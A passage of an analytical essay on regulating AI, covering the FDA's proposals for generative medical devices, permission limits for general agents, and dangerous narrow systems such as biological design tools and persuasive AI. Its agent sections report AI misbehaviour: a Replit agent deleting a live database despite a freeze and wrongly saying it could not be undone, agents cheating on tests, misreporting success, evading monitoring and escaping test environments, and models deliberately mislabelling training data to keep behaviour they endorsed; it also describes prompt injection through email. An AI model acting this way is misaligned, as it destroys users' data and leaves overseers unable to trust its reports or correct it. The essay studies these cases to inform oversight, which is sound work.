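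The physicians in that version scored about 20%, but they were not allowed to look anything up. The *Science* study addresses that objection. Another objection is that the journal publishes these cases because they puzzled experienced doctors, and a generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. The emergency cases are a fairer test of generalists, and there the gap falls from 47 points to 33, which is still very large.

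A simulation of this kind presents its information in clear sentences, but a real patient may forget a symptom, describe it badly or hide how much he drinks. A doctor examining a real patient can also see that he is sweating or feel that his abdomen is hard. A simulated patient never has to wait for a test, pay for it or suffer a complication from it, as a real patient might.

The mix of patients also affects how often a system's alarms are false. If one headache patient in 1,000 has a dangerous rare disease, a system that finds every such case but also suspects the disease in 5% of the other patients would raise about 50 false alarms for each real case. A test made up of diagnostic puzzles with definite answers can't measure how often a system suspects a rare disease in people who are basically well.

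In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the full scenarios named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35%, which was no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Many of the people using the models left out important details, and many didn't recognise the right answer among the models' suggestions. When the researchers replaced the people with simulated patients, the figure rose to about 61%, so testing with simulated patients overstated how well real people would do.

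Those were models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out illnesses they didn't have. Even so, the result gives good reason to doubt that an 83% score with a simulated patient would carry over to a real one. The Microsoft study is strong evidence that a general model can reason better than generalist doctors about the information in a case file, but it would take a trial like MASAI to find out whether patients do better when it is used in their care.

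### Advice without an intended use

A system such as MAI-DxO is hard to authorise even if it works. IDx-DR needed a trial of 900 people for one disease. At that rate, a system that diagnoses 1,000 diseases would need 900,000 people, and some rare diseases don't have 900 patients to enrol. According to 24x7, the hospital association also complains that 510(k) limits how many uses a company can seek approval for at a time.

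One way to fit a general model into the existing approval system is to let it talk with patients but not make clinical decisions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, a device the FDA cleared in December 2025, in which a language model speaks with the patient and fixed rules determine the clinical action under a clinician's supervision. However, the Congressional Research Service writes that the FDA does not appear to have authorised any generative device, and MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The accounts may differ only on whether a device counts as generative when its generative part makes no clinical decisions.

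People also take their medical questions to general chatbots. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. No regulator has authorised ChatGPT to diagnose anybody, but a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can say that it doesn't intend the product for diagnosis.

Approving medical AI by intended use has nearly the opposite effect to a narrow-first strategy, because specialised systems face the stricter test. A small company needs the FDA's permission to sell an app that diagnoses rashes, but a general model that gives the same answer about the same rash may not need it. The law was written for products whose makers know what they are for.

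In April 2026 the AMA asked Congress to close part of this gap. Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the AMA wanted the FDA to review chatbots whose answers work as clinical care rather than general information, and wanted a ban on presenting a chatbot as a licensed clinician. The first request would shift attention from what the company says about a chatbot to what the chatbot does. That standard is harder to get around but also harder to inspect, since the same chatbot may give general information and clinical care within a minute.

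### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA took up these problems on 18 August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. According to the FDA's page for the paper, it is neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency published a similar paper on AI in 2019 and did not issue its main guidance until years later.

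The agency suggests placing each function of a device on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, in four levels: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong answer. A function would need more evidence as either increases.

The risk of medical software depends on more than how independently it acts. In Innolitics' account of the FDA's examples, software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed strep throat is less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment on its own for a stroke. Software that tells someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital also ranks as high risk, although it only gives advice. This is better than a rule that treats all advice as safer than all action, because a frightened patient at home may have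 nobody else to ask.

The axes also address two ways of disguising a recommendation. An instruction would still count as an instruction if "talk to your doctor" were added to it. The FDA also asks how to treat conversations that start with general information and drift toward telling the patient what to do, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Sending too many people to hospital would count as a fault, as would sending too few.

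For evidence before sale, the agency suggests what it calls competency assessment, which it modelled loosely on how medicine trains and certifies doctors (FDA). Nobody tests a doctor on every case she might meet, and nobody can test a device on every sentence a patient might type. The company would first run the device through a large set of tests outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten elements, in four groups:

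| Group | Examples of what the tests would cover |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within its permitted scope when a user pushes it, admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical skill | Knowledge of guidelines, asking follow-up questions, calculating doses, explaining things clearly |
| Reliability | Giving consistent answers when someone rewords the question, and working for different groups of patients |
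| Agents | Planning safely, noticing when a software tool fails, stopping for a person before an irreversible step |

The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could test the device on real patients' records or with trained actors, or have clinicians judge its answers to real cases. For some devices, it would have to run a prospective trial. It could also run the device on live cases with its answers hidden from staff, which is called shadow deployment. This is a safe way to test software that reads scans, but it works less well for a chatbot, because patients don't get to answer the chatbot's questions.

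The FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice" when a question has no single right answer. This standard would bring device law closer to the rule that AI should act alone only where it outperforms people, though matching the median is a weaker requirement than beating it. Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how such a standard would fit with legal liability when a patient is harmed.

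### The model underneath, and agents

Many of these devices will run on a foundation model that belongs to another company. The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model by itself. But the model's owner may change the model after the FDA has authorised the device, and the device maker may not know.

The FDA asks what contracts or technical controls would let device makers detect such changes. It also raises the possibility of monitoring the foundation model as well as the device, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*. Innolitics suggests repeating a fixed test every night, which would reveal a sudden change in the answers to the test's questions but not a fault that appears only on other questions.

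Model developers could also give the FDA a confidential file on a model's design, training data and known medical failures, and device makers could cite that file in their applications. Filing would be voluntary and, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), would not authorise the model for any use. The FDA recognises that developers have limited reason to disclose this information. They might have more reason to if hospitals and device makers refused to buy models without a file.

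The agency says some agents would count as devices and others wouldn't, depending on what they do. It asks whether agents that count as devices need extra tests or oversight, but proposes no separate rules for them. The two axes, independence and harm, are harder to apply to an agent than to a single answer, because an agent that books a scan, reads the result and changes a prescription passes through several levels of both in one task.

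### Testing after sale instead of before

The most contested suggestion is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the company monitored it closely afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists possible monitoring methods, including repeating the original tests, having clinicians review samples of real use, and watching for a decline in performance.

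Innolitics supports the exchange because a trial before sale covers one version of a model with one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. It adds that such trials can bankrupt companies before they sell anything. Innolitics makes money by helping companies get devices cleared, and its staff have lobbied for this change since 2024. But two cases from outside medicine support its argument about unpredicted failures: Waymo's problems with school buses and OpenAI's problems with its long-running model both appeared during use.

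Adrienne Lenz, who advises device companies, is more doubtful. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), she points out that the FDA has said before that data collected after sale could fill gaps in the evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to allow this. Monitoring might also require new legal powers. Her more basic objection is that the FDA's paper doesn't discuss how companies should decide what a device with varying outputs is supposed to do, which has to be settled before anyone can set a passing mark for it.

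Reviewing samples also works badly for rare errors. Suppose a device has a million conversations a year and makes a dangerous mistake in 100 of them. If clinicians review a random 1%, they can expect to see one of those mistakes, and there is a 37% chance that they will see none. They would do better to concentrate on conversations that were followed by a hospital visit or a changed dose. The FDA also allows for a language model as the reviewer if it is independent of the company and the model developer. This would make it practical to review every conversation, but the reviewing model may miss the same mistakes as the model it reviews.

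### Objections from business, hospitals and doctors

The public sent more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes in principle but objects to the word "competency", arguing that a general mark would imply a human-like competence that the system may not have. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, wants companies to test a device on the particular tasks it is meant to perform, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to say where it is unreliable.

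This is a small-scale version of the dispute about narrow and general AI. Software can pass a doctor's exam and still lack skills that any doctor has, so the Chamber is right to distrust a general score. But users will ask an open-ended device about more than the listed tasks, and testing only those tasks leaves out the rest. The FDA's tests of whether a device stays within its scope would help, and a regulator could require them along with the task-by-task results the Chamber wants.

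The Chamber also says that companies and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on the axes. "People with these symptoms often need urgent care" and "go to hospital now" could lead a patient to do the same thing, yet the first might count as information and the second as direction. If direction requires much more evidence than information, companies will choose their wording to avoid the stricter requirement. The Chamber therefore wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, and it wants worked examples from different fields of medicine.

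It also objects to treating a device as riskier simply because patients use it. Information for a patient to discuss at the next appointment is less dangerous than advice to change a dose tonight. This distinction is fair, because the FDA's concern that patients often can't tell when an answer is wrong applies most strongly to advice they can follow without seeing a clinician.

Covington's lawyers note that the FDA didn't address whether a given function is a medical device in the first place. Until it does, the grid won't help regulate general chatbots, which may fall outside it. The lawyers add that the FDA doesn't explain how the grid relates to the agency's three existing risk classes or what evidence each part of the grid would require.

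*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This is hard to reconcile with demands that a doctor stay in charge. A doctor who must approve every answer but isn't responsible for it has little reason to check carefully, and a company whose product always needs approval can blame the doctor for mistakes. Doctronic's insurance and the idea of a licence that names the software both put responsibility on whoever controls the system.

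The AMA called for risk-based oversight that would protect patients and support responsible innovation, which is close to what the FDA proposes. The AMA disagrees more sharply with the FDA in the policies its delegates had already adopted, which do not provide for software that acts alone, the last level on the FDA's scale.

### The pilot that comes before authorisation

The FDA is letting some companies offer devices to patients before it authorises them. The programme, called TEMPO, covers digital devices for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, long-term pain and depression. It is open to generative AI but not specific to it. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency does not intend to enforce certain requirements, such as authorisation before sale, for the companies it selects, and that it has not yet evaluated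 whether their devices work for these uses.

According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, the exemption applies only to care under a particular Medicare payment programme. Patients must be treated under a clinician's supervision, and the device must not have the potential for serious risk to their health. Companies must collect and report data on real use, and the FDA expects them to seek normal authorisation later. The agency planned to choose up to about ten companies in each of four areas of medicine. It may also agree not to enforce its usual rules on informed consent and ethics review, which is surprising for devices whose benefits it hasn't evaluated.

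Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors, was the first company to join the FDA's digital device pilot, in July 2026. Three more had joined by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. Cadence Solutions helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs, and SonderMind offers an app for depression and anxiety. Limbic's product, Unpacked, is the closest to a general chatbot, since an AI voice agent conducts cognitive behavioural therapy with Medicare patients who have significant depression or anxiety.

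That use tests the rule in a case where the risk is serious, because some people with depression are suicidal and a voice agent that misses the signs could do grave harm. Patients' safety therefore depends largely on how closely the clinician follows the conversations. A clinician who hears about them once a month supervises the treatment but provides little supervision of the agent.

The data may also make the devices look more effective than they are. People tend to seek treatment when they feel worst, and many would improve somewhat without it, so a group of patients could report feeling better even if the therapy did nothing. The FDA suggests that companies propose performance goals and a statistical plan in advance. But to show that a device works, a company would need to compare its patients with similar patients who didn't use it, for example by giving clinics access at different times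 in random order. The programme is small enough, and has enough patients, to make that practical.

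## General agents with restricted tools

Medical regulators limit an AI system by specifying its intended use. A company can also limit a general model by restricting its tools, which works regardless of the model's stated purpose. The model keeps all its abilities, which developers have struggled to remove, but it can use only those that work through its tools. Licensing by domain relies heavily on such restrictions, because a licence for accounting does little to limit a model that can also access a factory's controls.

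### Permissions, isolation and approval

The Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents gathers ten principles from government guidance and developers' own documents. Of the measures it describes under these principles, three do the most to make a general agent behave like a narrow one: least privilege, isolation (which the report treats as part of least privilege) and human approval of certain steps.

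Under least privilege, an old rule in computer security, a program gets only the access its work requires. Bengio and colleagues adapt the rule to agents by changing their access to fit the current task. An agent that books a flight on Monday and edits a contract on Tuesday should no longer have the company's card number while editing the contract. Somebody must explicitly authorise any additional access.

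An isolated environment, or sandbox, is a computer or a closed-off part of one where an agent can work without affecting anything else. It has to restrict access to both files and the network, because an agent with unrestricted access to one may be able to use it to get around the restriction on the other. OpenAI's programming agent Codex, for example, starts without network access and can edit files only in its current workspace.

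Approval means the agent must stop and wait for a person's permission before it takes certain steps, especially irreversible ones. Singapore's guidance also requires approval for high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has reserved for their own approval. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before acting in the real world, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

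Whoever runs the agent often has to set these limits, because the developer can't impose them on software that anyone can download. Huawei Cloud warns that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, has all of its user's permissions on the computer when run without isolation. The company advises customers not to grant permissions "with a single click to save time". Bengio and colleagues found that governments and companies broadly agree on least privilege, but it is not yet an enforceable regulation.

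### An invoicing agent

Suppose a small company uses a general model as an agent to process bills from its suppliers. The agent can read the accounts inbox and write to one ledger, but it can't make payments. Every Friday an employee pays the new entries in the ledger, usually about 100. The bank lets her pay out at most $200,000 a week.

With its tools restricted, the model cannot use most of its skills. It may be able to write malicious software, but it cannot run programs or send messages. An inspector could take a few minutes to list every action its tools allow.

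An agent that keeps a company's ledger but can't make payments can still lose the company money. It might record $1,500 as $15,000, or copy a criminal's bank details from a fake invoice, and the employee who makes the payments pays whatever is recorded in the ledger. If she never checks the entries, the company's losses are limited only by her own bank permissions, which let her send up to $200,000 a week.

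Read access to email also carries risks. Anyone can send a message containing text that the model may treat as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. The inbox may also hold messages about salaries or lawsuits, which the agent could copy into a ledger that more people can read.

The company could tighten these controls without knowing anything more about the model. It could send invoices to a separate mailbox, give the agent access only to that mailbox, and let it add entries but not change old ones. It could also require the employee to phone any supplier whose bank details have changed. Checking all 100 entries for two minutes each would take her more than three hours, and by the end she might not be reading them. If five suppliers have new details and each call takes ten minutes, she could check the payments that would be hardest to recover in less than an hour.

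### Adding a tool that runs code

The company now wants the agent to compare the ledger with its bank statements, so it adds a tool that runs programs. Until then, the designers had chosen every operation the agent could perform. But a program can do almost anything a computer can, so what the agent can do now depends on which computer runs its programs and what that computer is connected to.

| Where the code runs | What the agent can reach |
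|---|---|
| Nowhere (no code tool) | The inbox and the ledger |
| A sandbox with copies of the statements and no network | The inbox, the ledger and the copies |
| The same sandbox with a network connection | Also any outside system that accepts a connection, so it could send out what it has read |
| The employee's laptop, under her login | Everything she can reach, which may include the bank account |

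In the last case, the agent may have payment rights even though the company never granted them. A list of permissions might include the same entry, "can run code", in all three cases with a code tool, so a licensing authority would have to inspect the computer as well as the list. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that would require renewal whenever a developer adds a tool, and renewal matters most when that tool runs code.

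A sequence of permitted steps can also be harmful. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI told US standards officials that incidents might result "from the specific order and combination of tool calls". For example, an agent may be allowed to read a letter about salaries and to connect to a website, but if it connects after reading the letter, it could leak the contents.

Mistakes in setting permissions are more dangerous with a general model than with a narrow one. If someone carelessly installed Mini-Enedina on the employee's laptop, it would still only calculate how shafts bend, whereas a general model may be able to use whatever else is on the laptop.

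### A deleted database

In July 2025 an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database while building an app for Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had also told the agent not to change any code without permission.

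The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete the live data, so the data was safe only as long as the agent obeyed. Lemkin would not have lost the data if the agent had lacked permission to write to or delete from the live database. It could have worked on a copy, and a person could have applied its changes after the freeze. Requiring Lemkin's approval would also have worked, provided the database itself rejected the command until he approved it.

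The agent told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a way to restore an earlier version of an app, including its database. Replit recovered the data, according to an interview quoted on a Spanish university blog, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. An agent's owner should therefore keep backups where the agent can't change or delete them, and should check them before accepting the agent's account of the damage.

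Other agents have ignored instructions too. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents sometimes cheat on tests after being told not to, even while mentioning the instruction in their reasoning.

It is hard to say how often agents do serious damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints from users, including 622 about destructive actions and 237 about unauthorised access. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of the complaints as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they don't show how many people used an agent without trouble. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more selective and lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions.

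*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. In some of these sessions, an agent added its code to the main version of a project without authorisation. As in Lemkin's case, the agents were able to do something they weren't supposed to do.

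### Cheating inside the limits

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do its job dishonestly. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The company counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected.

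Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so knowing who developed a model is little help in predicting how it will behave.

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The task required permission to delete files. The company could have protected files in use, but only if it had anticipated the problem.

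Small differences near the top of the ranking mean little, since Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance. But scenarios written to detect cheating probably offer more opportunities for it than processing a typical invoice does, so the rates in an office would probably be different. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

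Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability tests. In its cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The institute counts any forbidden or out-of-scope action that a model takes to achieve its goal as cheating, so its rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's. The models often didn't admit to cheating when testers asked them afterwards, so a company that relies on its agent's own reports could easily miss it.

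### How cheating spreads between agents

Many companies run agents in teams, where each can read the others' work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how this affects their behavior in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a short program, but one of the tests used to check it was faulty and would fail a correct program. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

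In the team experiments, agents shared a file that listed the code each teammate had submitted and whether it had passed the tests. The table combines results from several experiments.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, which the tests had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

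The contents of a colleague's file made the difference between cheating rates of 4% and 94%, even though read access to that file looks like about the safest permission an agent could have. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when Vaid added one sentence saying that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

Catching cheats didn't stop later agents from cheating. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A company would do better to remove a rejected cheat from the shared file than to leave it there with a label. Starting with a fresh agent also helps. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. The rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only written notes,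 compared with 32% for agents that had first seen an empty record. This supports Drexler's suggestion that developers reset a system's memory between jobs.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. One planted agent always cheated. Cheating among the others rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later, but it rose only to 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the habit didn't always last.

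Models differed here too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so invoicing agents may behave differently. Still, a model that cheats in nearly every case when it sees a teammate's cheat accepted would have had a cheating rate of only 7% on a licensing exam that tested agents one at a time. An authority would have to test agents in the teams they will work in.

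### How much autonomy people grant

Limits on an agent's permissions matter less if users loosen them. Bengio and colleagues summarise Anthropic's data on how people use its agents. Experienced users let the agent proceed without approving each action more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. The agents stop to check with the user more often as tasks become more complex.

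People seem to move from approving each of an agent's steps to watching it work and intervening when needed. This suits a long programming job, where they can notice a mistake in time to correct it. But it doesn't protect against a single command that deletes a database, because the damage may be complete before anyone can react.

The change is partly sensible and partly a result of fatigue. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both warn that people who get too many approval requests start accepting them without reading. Anthropic also found that a more autonomous agent is harder to oversee casually and gives its user more reason not to try. Microsoft's solution is to ask people to review only uncertain or high-impact actions.

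Bengio and colleagues want agents to earn autonomy through demonstrated reliability. Amazon's cloud division describes a version in which a system also loses some autonomy automatically after a security problem. Granting autonomy this way is close to licensing by domain, with the user as the licensing authority. But users often have very little evidence of an agent's reliability. Someone who clicks "always allow" after ten tasks without a serious error can't rule out that the agent makes serious errors on as many as 26% of tasks.

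### Whether permissions bound the damage

Supporters of tool limits can reply that the limits don't require trusting the model, because an agent without access to the bank account can't empty it, however often it cheats. I think this is largely right for the invoicing agent without the code tool. The company knows it can lose at most $200,000 in payments a week, and it could insure against that loss without knowing how often the model cheats.

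The bound is less comforting when many companies use the same model, as in the pharmacy example. If a thousand companies had the same arrangement and the same fault struck them all on one Friday, they could lose $200 million in total.

Restricting an agent's tools also works only if the agent stays within the restrictions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and reached other systems (Axios; *Anthropic has some alignment problems*). Bengio and colleagues say their recommended controls deal with agents that are faulty, misused or under an attacker's influence. They explicitly exclude agents that work as designed and pursue the wrong goals effectively, the case that worries MIRI most.

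Some harm also comes through the one action an agent needs to do its job. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) presents experiments in which leading models sabotaged code or mislabelled data. In one, models based on Claude had to label examples of behaviour for use in training. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), they knowingly chose the wrong label up to 86% of the time when the right one would have trained away behaviour they endorsed. A model that can only choose labels has almost no access to anything, but its choices could shape the next model. Tighter permissions wouldn't help, because the model must choose labels to do its job, so somebody would have to check the labels independently.

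Restricting tools also gives the least protection for some of the most useful agents. An agent that reads invoices needs few permissions, so a company can keep the possible loss small and largely ignore the model's character. A software engineering agent needs a tool that runs code and often a network connection. If it can reach the company's live systems, the possible loss may be most of the company, and safety then depends mainly on how the model behaves. On Gray Swan's test, the worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. An authority could reasonably license the invoicing agent because its permissions are limited, but it would also need strong evidence about an agent's conduct before licensing one with an engineer's access.

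## Specialised systems that are dangerous in themselves

Keeping an AI system narrow protects people from harms outside its job, but it does not make a dangerous job safe. A company can make an invoicing agent fairly safe by giving it few permissions, because recording bills is not a dangerous job. A program that designs poisons needs no email account or bank access to be dangerous, and the better it works, the more harm its owner can do with it.

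### Accident, misuse and loss of control

An accident happens when a system fails to do what its user wanted, as when a robotaxi drives into a closed lane. Misuse happens when someone uses a working system to hurt people. Making a system narrow does very little to prevent misuse, and it limits the kinds of accident the system can have but not the number. It helps most against loss of control, because a narrow system lacks the abilities it would need to resist human control.

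Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that people who doubt AGI is coming should still worry about AI. In its account, loss of control depends on AGI, but an expert planning a biological attack would need only a model that was good at biology. It predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

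The essay mentions translators who lost work to language models, and the extreme flattery of GPT-4o, which may have played a part in several suicides. These models are general by the definition used here, although they fall well short of AGI. The examples therefore show that AI can do harm before it matches people at everything, but not that narrow systems do harm. The biological example supports the second claim better, because many of the tools in that field are narrow.

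Outperforming people makes accidents rarer, but it can make misuse worse. Suppose a share *m* of a system's uses are attacks, and the system succeeds at whatever it attempts with probability *q*. An honest user loses *a* when it fails. A successful attack does harm *h*, counting only harm the attacker couldn't have done without the system. The average harm per use is

(1 − *m*)(1 − *q*)*a* + *mqh*

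Raising the system's competence, *q*, makes failures in honest use rarer but attacks more likely to succeed. It therefore reduces total harm only while *mh* is less than (1 − *m*)*a*, where *m* is the share of uses that are attacks, *h* is the harm from a successful attack and *a* is the harm from a failure in honest use. If a failure in honest use costs $1,000 and a successful attack does $10 million of damage, greater competence increases total harm once more than about one use in 10,000 is an attack.

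Those figures are invented. A crash record or an exam score measures only *q*, which is not nearly enough to judge a biology system but is nearly enough for a driving system, since an attacker gains little from a robotaxi that an ordinary car wouldn't provide.

### Biological design tools

A program that looks for new drugs normally avoids poisonous molecules. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition reports that such a program, run in reverse, can generate 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. It adds that quite a few scientists think existing safeguards are sufficient. A list of molecules is still far from a weapon, because someone has to make the substance and find a way to use it.

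RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment of 57 leading tools by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They rated 13 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing a closer look). RAND worries that attackers could use tools that design proteins or predict viral mutations to make a pathogen more dangerous. RAND calls existing assessments mostly static and descriptive, so the ratings are better evidence of what a tool could help with than of how much harm a real attacker could do.

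Many of these tools are already outside regulators' control. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), there are 1,107 AI biological tools across 76 countries, and developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Of those rated potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source, which would be eight of RAND's 13. Nobody can withdraw a program once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas California barred Waymo from freeways with one order.

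Refusing these tools autonomy wouldn't help much either, because an attacker would willingly approve every step himself. To prevent misuse in a domain, an authority has to control who can get the system, but most licensing proposals control only whether it can act without human approval.

Biological tools are hard to use, which is part of what currently protects people from them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that this may change. General agents can already do some of the work of choosing and operating such tools, so they may reduce the expertise a user needs. They may also become able to imitate parts of a tool that its makers have restricted.

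Later general systems complicate a policy of releasing narrow systems first. A biological tool may be tolerable while only trained specialists can run it, but if its makers publish it now, it will still be available when a general agent can run it for anyone. An authority would therefore have to judge the risk of a downloadable tool by what the general systems likely to exist later could do with it.

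AI may also increase laboratory accidents by allowing more people to attempt advanced biology, including hobbyists and people in poorly equipped laboratories who mean no harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* points out that laboratory accidents are frequent but usually limited, while misuse is rarer and often more severe.

Closing the whole field would be a mistake, because the same tools help researchers develop drugs and vaccines. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that defensive uses of AI deserve at least as much attention as the threat. A RAND report covered in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) calls the danger potentially catastrophic but manageable, and its nine recommendations include protecting the riskier tools and datasets. A regulator could leave protein structure prediction open and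 restrict some design tools to vetted laboratories, even though both are used in biology.

### Better persuaders than debate champions

AI already outperforms people at persuasion, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue with online survey participants about ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person.

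The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. When 43 of them returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, their effect was still 4.1 points smaller than the AI's. None of the 275 people tested in these experiments had a larger estimated effect than the AI.

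In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

The advantage seems to come from volume. AI sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

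Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

A robotaxi's safety record measures something its passengers want, but a persuasion score measures how well a system served whoever deployed it, and the people it targeted may not have wanted to be persuaded. Outperforming people is therefore a poor reason to grant a persuasion system autonomy, and in some settings it is a reason to refuse. Rivals' gains in persuasion also partly cancel out. If two opposing campaigns both use better persuaders, the result of the vote may not change, whereas safer robotaxis from rival companies make the streets safer for everybody.

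Hackenburg and colleagues add that a company whose model both campaigns use could gain influence by deciding what the model will argue for. AI with the wrong goals might also persuade the people who are supposed to audit it, which would make persuasion dangerous even if no human misused it.

Persuasive AI also has good uses. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with large ones, and that accurate AI could leave people better informed. A licence could permit persuasive AI for people who have asked to be persuaded, such as smokers trying to quit. It could also limit the AI to human speed, which removed its advantage in the experiment. But a campaign could still run a million conversations at that speed, so the licence would have to limit the number of conversations too.

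### AI research

Unlike a driving or medical system, an AI research system produces better AI, so limiting its own abilities would not limit the consequences of its work. A program that could only choose training experiments would be narrow by Aguirre's definitions, and it couldn't lie to anyone or break into a network. Yet companies would use its results to build general models.

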